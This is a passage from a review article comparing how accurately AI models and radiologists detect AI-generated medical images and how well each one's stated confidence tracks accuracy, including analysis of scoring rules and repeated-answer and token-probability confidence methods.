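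That assumption is less likely to hold as image generators improve. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested three multimodal models, including GPT-5-mini, and three specialised detectors on about 21,700 social media images from 2023 to 2025. They caught a smaller share of the newer fakes, while the false-alarm rate stayed fairly stable. Detection also varies between generators of the same age. On Kim and colleagues' portraits, GPT-5.5 caught 86.4% of Imagen 3's fakes but 71.2% of ChatGPT-4o's. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), Salamon, Franqueira and Li showed models a real face and a fake one together and asked which was fake. GPT-5.2 chose correctly 82.5% of the time on average, and 97.9% for the generator whose fakes it detected best. If a model's confidence doesn't fall on fakes that are harder to detect, calibration measured on an easier generator will overstate how well its confidence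 tracks its accuracy on a harder one.

### AI-generated X-rays

Most medical studies of fake images measure only whether the answer is right. The largest comparison of doctors and models on fake X-rays, by Tordjman and colleagues, appeared in *Radiology* in March 2026. The journal's publisher, the Radiological Society of North America, describes the study in *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026). Seventeen radiologists from six countries took part between April and August 2025.

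In the first phase, the radiologists rated the quality of 154 X-rays and gave diagnoses, without knowing that GPT-4o had made half of the images. Seven of the 17 noticed on their own that some were AI-generated. In the second phase, they knew some images were AI-generated and had to sort them from the real ones. They then did the same with 110 chest X-rays, half of them from RoentGen, an image generator built for chest X-rays. Four multimodal models performed both sorting tasks.

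Radiologists averaged 75% accuracy on GPT-4o's images (95% confidence interval 68% to 81%) and 70% on RoentGen's (62% to 78%), according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) reports that accuracy on GPT-4o's images was 85.1% for GPT-4o itself, 82.5% for GPT-5, 59.1% for Llama 4 Maverick and 56.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o was less accurate on RoentGen's images, at 75.5%, than on its own. The four models' accuracy on RoentGen's images ranged from 52% to 89%.

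Hall also quotes Tordjman as saying that experts failed to detect one in five AI-generated X-rays. If that is the radiologists' average miss rate on the first set, their overall accuracy of 75% implies that they called about 30% of the real X-rays fake. They would then have leaned slightly towards answering "AI" once they knew that fakes were present.

The abstract describes the models' task as a choice between real and GPT-4o-generated X-rays, and reports only accuracy. The abstract, RSNA's release and Hall's article don't mention asking the models how confident they were. The published results therefore can't show whether GPT-5 was less confident about the X-rays it got wrong, or whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was confident while doing little better than chance.

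In *When expertise fails*, Shapiro, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested three models in January 2026 on four images of vitiligo, a disease in which the skin loses its colour. Three images were real photographs and one was AI-generated. The researchers asked only, "Is this image real or AI-generated?" Gemini 3 Pro identified the fake but also called two of the real photographs AI-generated. ChatGPT-5.2 identified the fake and called one real photograph AI-generated. Claude 4.5 Sonnet called the fake real. When the researchers then told Claude that the image was AI-generated, it named all five medical inconsistencies they had identified in advance. Four images are far too few to estimate whether a model leans towards "real" or "AI-generated", but Claude's replies fit the pattern in the portrait test, where the reasons followed the answer.

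### When the patient's record names a source

An image in a hospital or an insurance office usually comes with a written record. In *Text Over Image*, Chiu, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested how much the record affects the judgement. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to edit real chest X-rays and close-up photographs of skin lesions so that each showed a different diagnosis. Two clinicians reviewed the edited images and kept only the plausible ones, which left 1,200 pairs of real and edited images.

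Seventeen models judged each image on its own, with basic patient details, and with one extra line in the record, while the image stayed the same. The line described the image as coming from a hospital, as "AI-preprocessed", or as edited by Nano Banana, the popular name for Google's image editor.

When the record named the AI editor, accuracy on real images fell by an average of 61.1 points. MedGemma-27B, an open medical model, went from recognising 97.6% of real chest X-rays to recognising none. Accuracy on edited images rose by about as much, 59 to 64 points depending on the image set, so the models had become no better at telling real images from edited ones. The extra line mostly made them more likely to call any image edited, which signal detection theory describes as a shift in criterion.

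A careful person would also believe a hospital record that listed an image as altered by an AI editor, and the models were wrong only because the researchers had attached a false label. MedGemma-27B's errors are harder to excuse in a further test, where Chiu and colleagues told it to ignore the source line. They used images that the model had judged correctly until the label appeared. With the new instruction, it was right on 17.2% of the public chest X-rays and 1.8% of the skin images. It was right on more than 90% of the same images when they were shown without any record.

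The researchers did ask for confidence in one place. Their proposed remedy has several steps:

1. A second language model looks for entries in the record that could give away the answer.
2. The first model judges the image again with those entries changed to "Unknown", to see whether its answer changes.
3. It judges the image without any record and rates its confidence as high, medium or low.
4. If the answer changed in step 2 and the confidence in step 3 is not high, the system uses the answer from the cleaned record. Otherwise it uses the answer from the image alone.

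They never compared these ratings with accuracy, but their results allow a partial check. On 488 public chest X-rays, MedGemma-27B's image-only answers were wrong 40 times. Replacing 61 answers that had medium or low confidence left four errors in total, so at least 36 of those 61 must have been wrong, and at most four of the other 427 were.

This apparently excellent discrimination may not reflect an ability to spot errors, because all 488 images appear to have been real. The model could be wrong only by answering "fake", so, as with the brain scans, giving lower confidence to every "fake" answer would produce the same pattern. Lingshu-7B, the other model in this part of the study, rated its confidence as high in every case where the ratings affected the outcome.

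Some confidence data on fake medical images exist. *GazeVaLM* collected ratings from both models and radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* describes another study, in which 182 radiologists rated their confidence from one to five on 10 real and 20 AI-generated images. But none of the studies by Tordjman, Shapiro and Chiu compared a model's stated confidence with the accuracy of its answers. There is not even a basic calibration figure for real scans edited to show a different disease, the kind of fake most useful for insurance fraud.

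The tests also lag behind current image generators. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, had radiologists judge chest X-rays from gpt-image-2 and Gemini 3 Pro Image, both more recent than the generators Tordjman and colleagues used. Kim and colleagues found the improvement in GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 using portraits made in July 2025. A hospital would have to test those models on current medical fakes, mixed with real scans in realistic proportions, before relying on an answer such as "AI, 95" about an X-ray.

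## Model confidence compared with radiologists' confidence

Doctors also misjudge how accurate their answers are, and a model's overconfidence is less alarming if radiologists are equally overconfident on the same images. The most useful studies therefore have radiologists and models rate their confidence on the same images, using the same scale. Two projects came close to this in 2026. *GazeVaLM* gave both groups the same chest X-rays but published confidence ratings only for the models. RadLE 2.0 scored both groups on a single measure that combines accuracy and confidence, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

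### The same chest X-rays for radiologists and models

In *GazeVaLM*, Wong and colleagues paired each real chest X-ray with a synthetic one generated from the same written report, giving 60 images in total. An independent radiologist had already removed synthetic images with obvious flaws, such as distorted anatomy. The sixteen radiologists diagnosed the images and, about ten days later, sorted the real ones from the synthetic ones. By then they knew that some were synthetic, but not how many. The six models also did both tasks, with a new chat for every image, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

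The table gives the results for sorting real from synthetic images. The last two columns show the overconfidence gap under two ways of converting the four confidence grades to percentages. One spaces the grades evenly from 0% to 100%, and the other spaces them evenly from 50%, a pure guess, to 100%.

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence (1–4) | Gap if a 1 means 0% | Gap if a 1 means 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
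| GPT 5.2 Thinking | 71.7% | 3.00 | −5 points | +12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.7% | 3.83 | +28 points | +31 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 65.0% | 2.83 | −4 points | +16 points |
| Grok 4.1 | 58.3% | 3.70 | +32 points | +37 points |
| Llama 4 | 55.0% | 3.37 | +24 points | +34 points |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 50.0% | 3.10 | +20 points | +35 points |
| Radiologists | 80.1% | not given | – | – |

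Wong and colleagues conclude that the models are systematically overconfident. Both conversions support this for Gemini, Grok, Llama and DeepSeek. For GPT 5.2 and Claude, it depends on how a confidence rating of 3 is interpreted. Average confidence was also a poor guide to which models were more accurate. DeepSeek did no better than guessing, yet its average confidence was slightly higher than that of GPT 5.2, the most accurate of the six.

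The paper does not report whether each model was more confident when it was right, but the average ratings limit how well confidence could have tracked accuracy for two of them. Gemini got 20 of the 60 images wrong. Its ratings add up to 230 out of a possible 240, so it rated at most ten answers below the maximum of 4. At least ten of its 20 mistakes therefore got the top rating. Even if every lower rating fell on a mistake, its AUROC would be at most 0.75. By the same arithmetic, Grok gave the top rating to at least seven of its 25 mistakes.

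The procedure Wong and colleagues describe for the radiologists includes no confidence rating, and the results leave the radiologists' confidence blank. The paper also gives neither accuracy nor confidence for the diagnosis task, so it omits the comparison a hospital would most want to see. Because the researchers released the models' individual answers and ratings, others can calculate the models' calibration and discrimination, but not the radiologists'.

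Even the radiologists' lead in accuracy is uncertain, because with only 60 images, GPT 5.2's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 59% to 81%. The lead also depends on how realistic the fakes are. In an earlier study by the same group, *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), sixteen radiologists recognised 96.6% of the generated images as fake. That figure leaves out mistakes on real images, so it isn't directly comparable with 80.1%, but removing the least realistic fakes probably made the later test harder.

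### RadLE 2.0 and its points rule

RadLE is a set of deliberately difficult radiology cases from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) used the first version, which has 50 cases, to compare the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists, trainees and five models. Board-certified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best model, 30%. GPT-5 did better on MRI (45%) than on X-rays (31%) or CT (22%).

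Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the API. The comparison with trainees is less clear than the title suggests, because the original paper puts trainees at 53% to 58% on each type of scan, and those figures can't average to their overall score of 45%.

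RadLE 2.0, from July 2026, has 200 cases and adds a confidence grade from 0 to 4 for each diagnosis. "I don't know" is an allowed answer. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a panel of radiologists scored 988.7 of 2,000 points. The best of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

A right diagnosis with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. A maximum of 2,000 points over 200 cases works out at 10 points per case. The Decoder gives the rule in words and does not specify the points for the grades in between. The simplest version would have gains and losses match at every grade. If a grade puts s points at stake and the diagnosis has a probability p of being right, then:

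expected score = p × s − (1 − p) × s = s(2p − 1)

| Chance that the diagnosis is right | "I don't know" | Middle grade (5 points at stake) | Top grade (10 points at stake) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 60% | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| 90% | 0 | +4 | +8 |

When a diagnosis has more than a 50% chance of being right, a higher stake gives a higher expected score, so the best policy is to claim top confidence. Below 50%, it is best to say "I don't know" or choose a grade with nothing at stake. The middle grades are never the best choice, however many points they carry. For a diagnosis with a 60% chance of being right, a radiologist who gives a middle grade would score half as much, on average, as one who claims to be certain.

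Such a rule is not proper, since it rewards exaggeration. A proper scoring rule has to penalise confident mistakes more heavily. One based on the Brier score would give 10 × [1 − 4(c − y)²] points, where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. Full confidence would gain 10 points when right and lose 30 when wrong. A confidence of 50% would always score 0. If a diagnosis had a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% would gain 0.4 points on average, and stating 100% would lose 6.

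If RadLE 2.0 has matching gains and losses at every grade, its main index rewards getting diagnoses right and knowing which ones are more likely wrong than right. It gives no credit for distinguishing a diagnosis with a 55% chance of being right from one with a 95% chance, although a doctor would treat them very differently. It also favours whoever understands the scoring rule, so a radiologist who uses the grades honestly would lose points to a model that has learned to choose only between grade 4 and "I don't know".

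The same total can also come from very different behaviour. A model would score about 758 if it stated top confidence in all 200 cases and got 69% right, or if it gave 76 right diagnoses with top confidence and declined the other 124 cases. The radiologists' 988.7 could similarly come from getting 75% right with top confidence in every case, or from 99 right diagnoses with top confidence and 101 refusals.

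On RadLE 2.0's separate accuracy index, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of any model and almost level with the radiologists, but its confidence-weighted score was at least 230 points lower than theirs. Since the two had nearly the same number of right diagnoses, most of that difference must come from the confidence grades they gave and the cases they declined. The radiologists probably declined more of the cases they would have got wrong, or gave their mistakes lower grades. Gemini could instead have lost points by grading its right answers too low, but that seems unlikely because it gave the top rating to at least 50 of the 60 chest X-rays in *GazeVaLM*. This is the best evidence so far that radiologists judge their own answers better than a model of similar accuracy does, though it comes from one panel and one set of hard cases.

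RadLE 2.0 also has a handover index, which combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it handles alone and how well it passes on the uncertain ones. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led that index, so each of the three indices has a different winner. Open-weight models and models trained for medicine did worst because they attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. According to The Decoder, the research team thinks several models would have scored much higher if they had declined more often. Under the matching rule, declining a group of diagnoses raises the score whenever fewer than half of them are right.

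### How well clinicians' confidence tracks their accuracy

Radiologists scored better on RadLE 2.0, but their confidence may still be inaccurate. Bercovich and Ackerman tested this on bone X-rays in a study published in *Radiology* in 2026. According to *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* (גואטה, 2026), a report on the Israeli news site ynet, 28 radiologists and 50 other clinicians, including orthopaedists and paediatricians, decided whether X-rays showed a bone tumour or normal bone. They made 2,806 decisions on 48 images of varying difficulty. On the hardest cases, they were right about 37% of the time but were still about 80% confident.

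That is an overconfidence gap of about 43 points, as large as many found in models. But 37% accuracy is worse than guessing on a question with two answers, so many of these X-rays must have looked like the opposite of what they were. A normal bone that looks diseased will lead participants to answer confidently and wrongly. The size of the gap also depends on how researchers choose the hard cases. If they choose the images that most participants got wrong, accuracy will be low by definition, but confidence can stay high. The gap would be smaller if averaged over all 48 images. Bercovich describes the result as a human limitation in decision-making, not a sign that doctors are unprofessional.

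Similar results go back at least to 2013, when Meyer and colleagues studied physicians' confidence in their diagnoses. According to *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, physicians' confidence exceeded their accuracy by more as cases became harder, although the researchers had expected both to fall. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* cites the same study as linking overconfidence to fewer requests for diagnostic tests. An overconfident doctor may therefore skip a test that would have revealed the mistake.

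In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, interns' accuracy fell from 65% on easy cases to 40% on difficult ones, while their mean confidence rating fell only from 6.34 to 5.41. Differences in confidence explained 18% of the variation in accuracy on easy cases but 2% on difficult ones, and giving the interns feedback did not help.

Participants' confidence also varied little between cases in *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*. Across seven cases, the share who answered correctly ranged from 35% to 70%, but mean confidence stayed between 6.1 and 7.2 on a scale of 1 to 10. Mean confidence was 6.3 for the case that only 35% got right.

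These averages over cases show that clinicians, like models, lower their confidence too little when questions get harder. They don't show whether an individual clinician is less confident about their own mistakes. *AI calls the bluff* gives some evidence on this from one radiologist, who classified breast lesions as benign or malignant and got 65% right:

| The radiologist's answer | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
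|---|---|---|
| "Malignant" | 3.59 | 2.92 |
| "Benign" | 3.14 | 3.27 |

When this radiologist answered "malignant", lower confidence was a sign that the lesion might be benign. When the answer was "benign", confidence was slightly higher for missed cancers than for lesions that really were benign, though with only about 15 missed cancers, the difference could easily be chance. Either way, the confidence scores were least useful for detecting missed cancers, the more dangerous kind of mistake. The study's explanation is that the radiologist tended to answer "malignant" when in doubt, so many of the doubtful cases received that answer.

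When beginners are highly confident in a diagnosis, they can be about as accurate as highly confident experts. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a European study of melanoma on the face, divided its participants into four groups by experience. In every group, high-confidence diagnoses were right 76% to 80% of the time. For the three models that Dolphin and Knowles tested on skin photographs, high-confidence diagnoses were right only 47% to 67% of the time, though the cases were harder.

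Amini (2024) points out in *Confidence Calibration* that radiologists routinely make probabilistic forecasts but rarely check whether they are valid. To allow such checks, nine radiologists agreed on three phrases for the chance that a soft-tissue cancer had returned after surgery: low (up to 15%), intermediate (15% to 85%) and high (above 85%). They added these phrases to their reporting software, and after 16 months Amini reviewed the reports. The confidence data therefore come from ordinary work, with patients' full records available, rather than from a test. However, the intermediate range is so broad that it would count as calibrated at almost any recurrence rate.

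### Radiologists' confidence about fake images

The largest group of radiologists to rate their confidence in authenticity judgements took part in Cronshaw and Williams's 2026 study, which AuntMinnie describes. The 182 radiologists saw 10 real images and 20 made with a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. They correctly identified 83.4% of the real images and 75.0% of the fakes. Their mean confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, was 3.56 for real images and 3.50 for fakes.

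This comparison is between real and fake images, not between right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether radiologists can tell when they are wrong. Suppose their confidence was 0.7 points higher when they were right than when they were wrong, which would be a useful difference. Because they were right only 8.4 percentage points more often on real images than on fake ones, their average confidence would be just 0.084 × 0.7, or about 0.06 points, higher on real images, which is the difference Cronshaw and Williams found. Radiologists whose confidence was unrelated to their accuracy could also have produced that difference by chance.

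The radiologists' accuracy varied more between types of scan than between real and fake images. They were right on 91% of X-rays, 88% of ultrasound images, 77% of MRI images and 70% of CT images. A better test of their confidence would be whether it was lower for CT images. Experience and familiarity with AI made no difference to accuracy, but radiologists whose specialty matched the image did slightly better (80.7% against 76.9%).

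Other specialists find generated images about as hard to identify as radiologists do. In *Assessing realism of artificial intelligence-generated colorectal polyp images*, 53 endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, correctly identified 66% of the generated polyps and 80% of the real ones. Like Cronshaw and Williams's radiologists, they mistook generated images for real ones more often than the reverse.

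*Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* tested whether knowing that some images are fake makes doctors less sure of their diagnoses. In the study, 42 medical students and doctors diagnosed chest X-rays as healthy, pneumonia or fluid around the lung. Halfway through, the researchers told them that the remaining images would include AI-generated ones. Mean confidence then fell by 0.25 from 4.73, and accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points from 61.9%. Neither change was statistically significant, so any effect was too small for a study of this size to detect.

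### Why figures for people and models are hard to compare

Studies of people often correlate confidence with accuracy across individuals, as the portrait experiment with volunteers did, while studies of models correlate them across one model's answers. Similar correlations can therefore mean different things. *Family medicine residents’ skill levels in emergency chest X-ray interpretation* reports a correlation of 0.39 between physicians' confidence and their scores, and Han and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.36 for GPT-5 on ultrasound cases. The first correlation shows that more confident physicians tended to be better readers, partly because the group included radiology residents, who were far more confident than the others (88% on average, against 64% to 67%). It doesn't show whether any of them knew which of their own readings were wrong, whereas GPT-5's correlation compares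 confidence with accuracy across the model's own answers.

A weak correlation between people's average confidence and their average accuracy can also hide some awareness of which cases are going badly. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, residents' average confidence explained only 3% of the differences in their average accuracy. Yet the cases they got right seemed clearly less complex to them, and took less effort, than the ones they got wrong.

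Pooling a panel's answers mixes comparisons within each radiologist's answers with comparisons between radiologists. For example, one radiologist might get 90 of 100 X-rays right and always give a confidence rating of 4, while another gets 60 of 100 right and always gives a 2. Neither rates right answers higher than wrong ones, so each has an AUROC of 0.50. Pooling their 200 answers raises the AUROC to 0.70, because the more accurate radiologist gives the higher ratings.

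Pooling radiologists' ratings can also make the AUROC too low. Suppose two radiologists each get 75 of 100 cases right. One always rates their confidence 4 when right and 3 when wrong, and the other always rates it 2 when right and 1 when wrong. Each has a perfect AUROC of 1, but the pooled AUROC is 0.75. A fair comparison would calculate AUROC for each radiologist separately and then average them.

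An average is also of little use in judging whether a model could replace or assist a particular doctor. On X-rays generated by ChatGPT, the radiologists' average accuracy was 75%, but individual accuracy ranged from 58% to 92%, according to RSNA. A model with 85% accuracy would be more accurate than the average radiologist but less accurate than the best. If a panel votes on or discusses each case instead, its answer may be better than a typical member's, and comparing the model with the panel then sets a standard that no single doctor on duty can meet.

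Rating scales also make comparison difficult, because a radiologist and a model may both write 3 for "high" without meaning the same probability. *GazeVaLM* shows how much converting ratings to percentages can change the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Asking both for the probability that their answer is right would make their calibration easier to compare. AUROC doesn't require this conversion, but coarser scales produce more ties, so it would still be unfair to compare a radiologist's AUROC on a four-point scale with a model's on a 101-point scale.

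Tests also leave out information that doctors normally have, and what they leave out varies. Wang and colleagues asked four radiologists to spot synthetic chest X-rays and told them the patient's age and sex, the disease and a relevant finding. The radiologists answered only yes or no, without stating their confidence. Haupt and colleagues gave the models only the wrist X-ray. Missing information can make a large difference to accuracy. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* cites a test of the older model GPT-4V on 206 clinical images, in which the share of correct first diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 29.1% when the model also received the clinical context.

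Test conditions may not change radiologists' confidence by the same amount as their accuracy. A radiologist used to reading scans alongside a patient's history may become more cautious without it, or may keep the confidence that was justified in daily work. The pace of a test can have a similar effect. In *GazeVaLM*, the radiologists spent an average of 26.5 seconds on each diagnosis and 8.9 seconds on deciding whether an image was real. To find out whose confidence is more reliable in a clinic, researchers would have to give radiologists and models the same records, give the radiologists their usual time, and ask both groups to rate their confidence in every answer.

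## Repeated answers and token probabilities as alternatives to the stated score

A model that names a different disease each time someone shows it the same X-ray is probably guessing, even if it writes "confidence 90" every time. Researchers can estimate confidence without the stated score by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answers agree. They can also read the probabilities the model assigns internally to the words of its answer, if the company that runs it allows this. On some medical images, agreement picks out wrong answers much better than the stated score does. But neither agreement nor these probabilities can detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

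### Agreement between repeated answers

To measure consistency-based confidence, researchers send a model the same image and prompt many times, with the temperature above 0 so that the answers can vary. They usually take the most frequent answer as the model's answer. The simplest confidence score is the majority share, which is the percentage of responses that give that answer. If 12 of 20 responses are A, the majority share is 60%.

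The majority share ignores how the other eight answers are spread. Shannon entropy, H, takes this into account:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that chose option i. H is 0 when every answer is the same, and reaches its maximum, log₂k, when the answers are spread evenly over all k options. Han and colleagues convert it to a score between 0 and 1:

entropy score = 1 − H / log₂k

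With five options, log₂k is about 2.32, which gives these results:

| 20 answers to one case | Majority share | Entropy score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 A | 100% | 1.00 |
| 18 A, 2 B | 90% | 0.80 |
| 12 A, 8 B | 60% | 0.58 |
| 12 A, 2 each for B, C, D and E | 60% | 0.24 |
| 10 A, 10 B | 50% | 0.57 |

The entropy score is not a probability of being right, since an even split between two diagnoses gets 0.57 even though the model prefers neither. Both scores are also imprecise, because a model that chooses A 60% of the time may easily choose it 10 or 14 times out of 20.

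Counting repeated free-text answers takes an extra step, since "left ventricle" and "the left ventricular region" are the same answer. Byun and colleagues used a small language model to group answers with the same meaning before counting them.

### Twenty answers to each ultrasound case

Han and colleagues collected 20 answers from each of four models on each of their 94 ultrasound quiz cases. A typical case had four images, sometimes including CT or MRI, and a line of text with the patient's age, sex, and main complaint or history. Users of the quiz site, mainly radiologists and trainees, got a median of 59% right. By majority vote over the 20 answers, Gemini 3 Pro got 72% right, GPT-5 68%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 55% and GPT-4o 47%.

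The researchers also devised a hybrid score. For each option, they multiply the share of answers that chose it by the mean confidence stated in those answers, then take the highest result. Suppose a model answers A 12 times with a mean confidence of 80, and B 8 times with a mean confidence of 90:

- A: (12 × 80) / 20 = 48
- B: (8 × 90) / 20 = 36

The model's answer is A, with a hybrid score of 48.

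Each cell below gives the AUROC, where higher is better, followed by the expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better:

| Model | First stated score | Majority share | Entropy score | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532 / 0.208 | 0.790 / 0.168 | 0.779 / 0.119 | 0.826 / 0.122 |
| GPT-5 | 0.719 / 0.176 | 0.740 / 0.206 | 0.755 / 0.140 | 0.767 / 0.098 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.706 / 0.340 | 0.668 / 0.304 | 0.671 / 0.266 | 0.676 / 0.192 |
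| GPT-4o | 0.597 / 0.468 | 0.577 / 0.413 | 0.576 / 0.377 | 0.629 / 0.356 |

The difference is clearest for Gemini. Its first stated score was little better than chance at separating right from wrong answers (95% confidence interval 0.439 to 0.625), while its majority share separated them fairly well (0.682 to 0.897).

For Claude, the first stated score had the highest AUROC, but its interval (0.602 to 0.810) overlaps almost completely with the hybrid's (0.568 to 0.785). When Han and colleagues averaged the scores that accompanied Claude's majority answer, the AUROC fell to 0.636, so they suspect that the first score did well by chance. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because they checked the first score against Claude's first answer, which was right in 46 cases, and the majority share against its majority answer, which was right in 52.

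The hybrid's ECE is low partly because multiplying the majority share by a confidence below 100% always lowers the score, which helps any model whose scores are too high. Claude's ECE fell from 0.304 with the majority share to 0.192 with the hybrid, but its AUROC rose only from 0.668 to 0.676. The entropy score has a similar advantage, since it turns an 18–2 split into 0.80 instead of 0.90. The lower ECE therefore doesn't show that either score is better at finding mistakes.

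Repeating the question is expensive for models that reason at length:

| Model | Time per case, 1 answer | Time per case, 20 answers | Tokens, 1 answer | Tokens, 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71 seconds | 29 minutes | 6,348 | 127,879 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 seconds | 18 minutes | 8,774 | 178,114 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 29 seconds | 13 minutes | 5,551 | 110,344 |
| GPT-4o | 6 seconds | 2 minutes | 4,353 | 86,877 |

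The times are totals for all 20 requests. A hospital could send the requests in parallel, which would save time but not tokens. Han and colleagues found that about 10 answers were enough for stable results, which would halve the token use.

Repeated answers require much less extra computation when a model answers in a word or two. In Byun and colleagues' tests of small open models, a yes-or-no answer took about three tokens, so 20 answers needed about as much output as two requests for an answer with a stated score. This comparison excludes the computation needed to process the image each time.

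### Reading the token probabilities

Token probabilities require only one answer per question. For a multiple-choice question, Dang and colleagues read the probability of each option's letter at the point where the model writes its answer, then rescale these probabilities to add up to 1. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.54, "B" 0.06 and the other letters almost nothing, its confidence in A is 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.90.

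When a diagnosis spans several tokens, each token has its own probability, and researchers have to combine them. *EVADE* (2026), which describes a system for questions about medical images, uses their geometric mean. Long medical terms can make such averages misleading. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Anticholinergic Toxicity", which one model splits into five tokens. The first token, "Ant", had a low probability, but the remaining tokens were nearly certain once "Ant" was written. The average probability was 0.754, although the diagnosis was wrong.

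Suppose a diagnosis is five tokens long, and the first token has a probability of 0.2 and the other four have 0.95 each. The model's chance of writing that diagnosis is the product of these probabilities, about 16%, but their ordinary average is 0.80 and their geometric mean is 0.70. However, the product tends to give longer names lower scores, and it splits the probability of one disease among its spellings.

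Token probabilities are also harder to interpret in reasoning models. If a model has already written "this is clearly a fracture" in its reasoning, the word "fracture" in the final answer will have a probability near 100%. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) therefore warns against treating this probability as a measure of the model's uncertainty before it reasoned. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by cutting off the reasoning at 90% of its length and asking for an answer.

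Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that Claude models have never returned them, and that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did but Gemini 3.1 Pro does not. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) lists OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI among the providers that return them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports receiving them from 164 of 710 working connections (23%) on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies. Companies may withhold token probabilities because they make a model easier to copy, since they show how likely each alternative word was as well as which word the model chose.

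### Combining token probability and stated confidence

Dang and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities on six general tests of questions about images, none specifically medical. Neither signal was always better. On the test where Qwen2.5-VL-7B's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.36, its token probabilities reached 0.86, but GPT-4o's token probabilities had an ECE of 0.55 on a test about diagrams.

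They then combined the signals:

1. They take the token probability and the stated confidence for the model's chosen option, and measure how closely the two agree.
2. They add two measures of how strongly the token probabilities favour one option over the others.
3. On questions with known answers, they fit a formula that turns these five numbers into a probability of being right. A rise in any of the five can never lower the result.
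4. They shift all the results up or down until their average equals the model's accuracy.

This combination greatly reduced calibration error. For InternVL3.5-8B on a set of expert-level questions, stated confidence, the better of the two signals, had an ECE of 0.419, and the combination had an ECE of 0.024. But AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.60. Dang and colleagues found the effect on AUROC inconsistent across models and tests. The fourth step alone would remove much of any general overconfidence, so the low ECE is weak evidence that the two signals complement each other.

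*EVADE* uses a simpler weighted average of stated confidence and token probability, and chooses the weight on separate cases. Neither method works with a model whose token probabilities are hidden.

### Twenty-seven methods on medical text

Ren and colleagues ran the broadest medical comparison, which used no images. They tested 10 methods based on token probabilities, 13 based on agreement and 4 that ask the model to assess its own answer. The 583 cases came from simulated patients, doctor–patient conversations and medical licensing questions with the options removed. The models had to name a diagnosis after seeing between 1% and 100% of each case. Every method could be tested on the open model Llama 3.1, but only 11 could be tested on GPT-4.1.

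The table gives the AUROC of the best method of each kind:

| Model and cases | Token probabilities | Agreement | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, simulated patients | 0.593 | 0.652 | 0.670 |
| Llama 3.1, conversations | 0.560 | 0.628 | 0.636 |
| Llama 3.1, licensing questions | 0.766 | 0.685 | 0.641 |
| GPT-4.1, simulated patients | – | 0.622 | 0.682 |
| GPT-4.1, conversations | – | 0.593 | 0.628 |
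| GPT-4.1, licensing questions | – | 0.667 | 0.642 |

Stated confidence did best in four of the six comparisons, even though picking the best of 13 methods gave agreement more chances to score well by luck. Most of the differences were small. Stated confidence was the least stable, however. When the researchers repeated one or two parts of a conversation in different words, without adding medical information, Llama's stated scores for the same case varied about twice as much as its agreement scores and three times as much as its token scores.

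Ren and colleagues also used each signal to decide when a simulated doctor should stop asking questions and give a diagnosis. With token probabilities, the doctor stopped after an average of 5 utterances and was right 24% of the time. With agreement between repeated answers, it stopped after 18 and was right 30% of the time. With stated confidence, it stopped after 25 and was right 36% of the time. A stricter threshold for token probabilities would have kept the conversation going longer, so part of the difference may come from the choice of thresholds.

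### Mistakes that a model repeats

If a model has learned to mistake the growth plate in a child's wrist for a fracture, it may answer "fracture" 20 times out of 20, with a high token probability each time. Agreement shows how strongly the model favors one answer over the alternatives, not how likely that answer is to be true. Ren and colleagues describe a patient whose only symptom is a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, but a model trained on far more cases of flu may answer "flu" every time.

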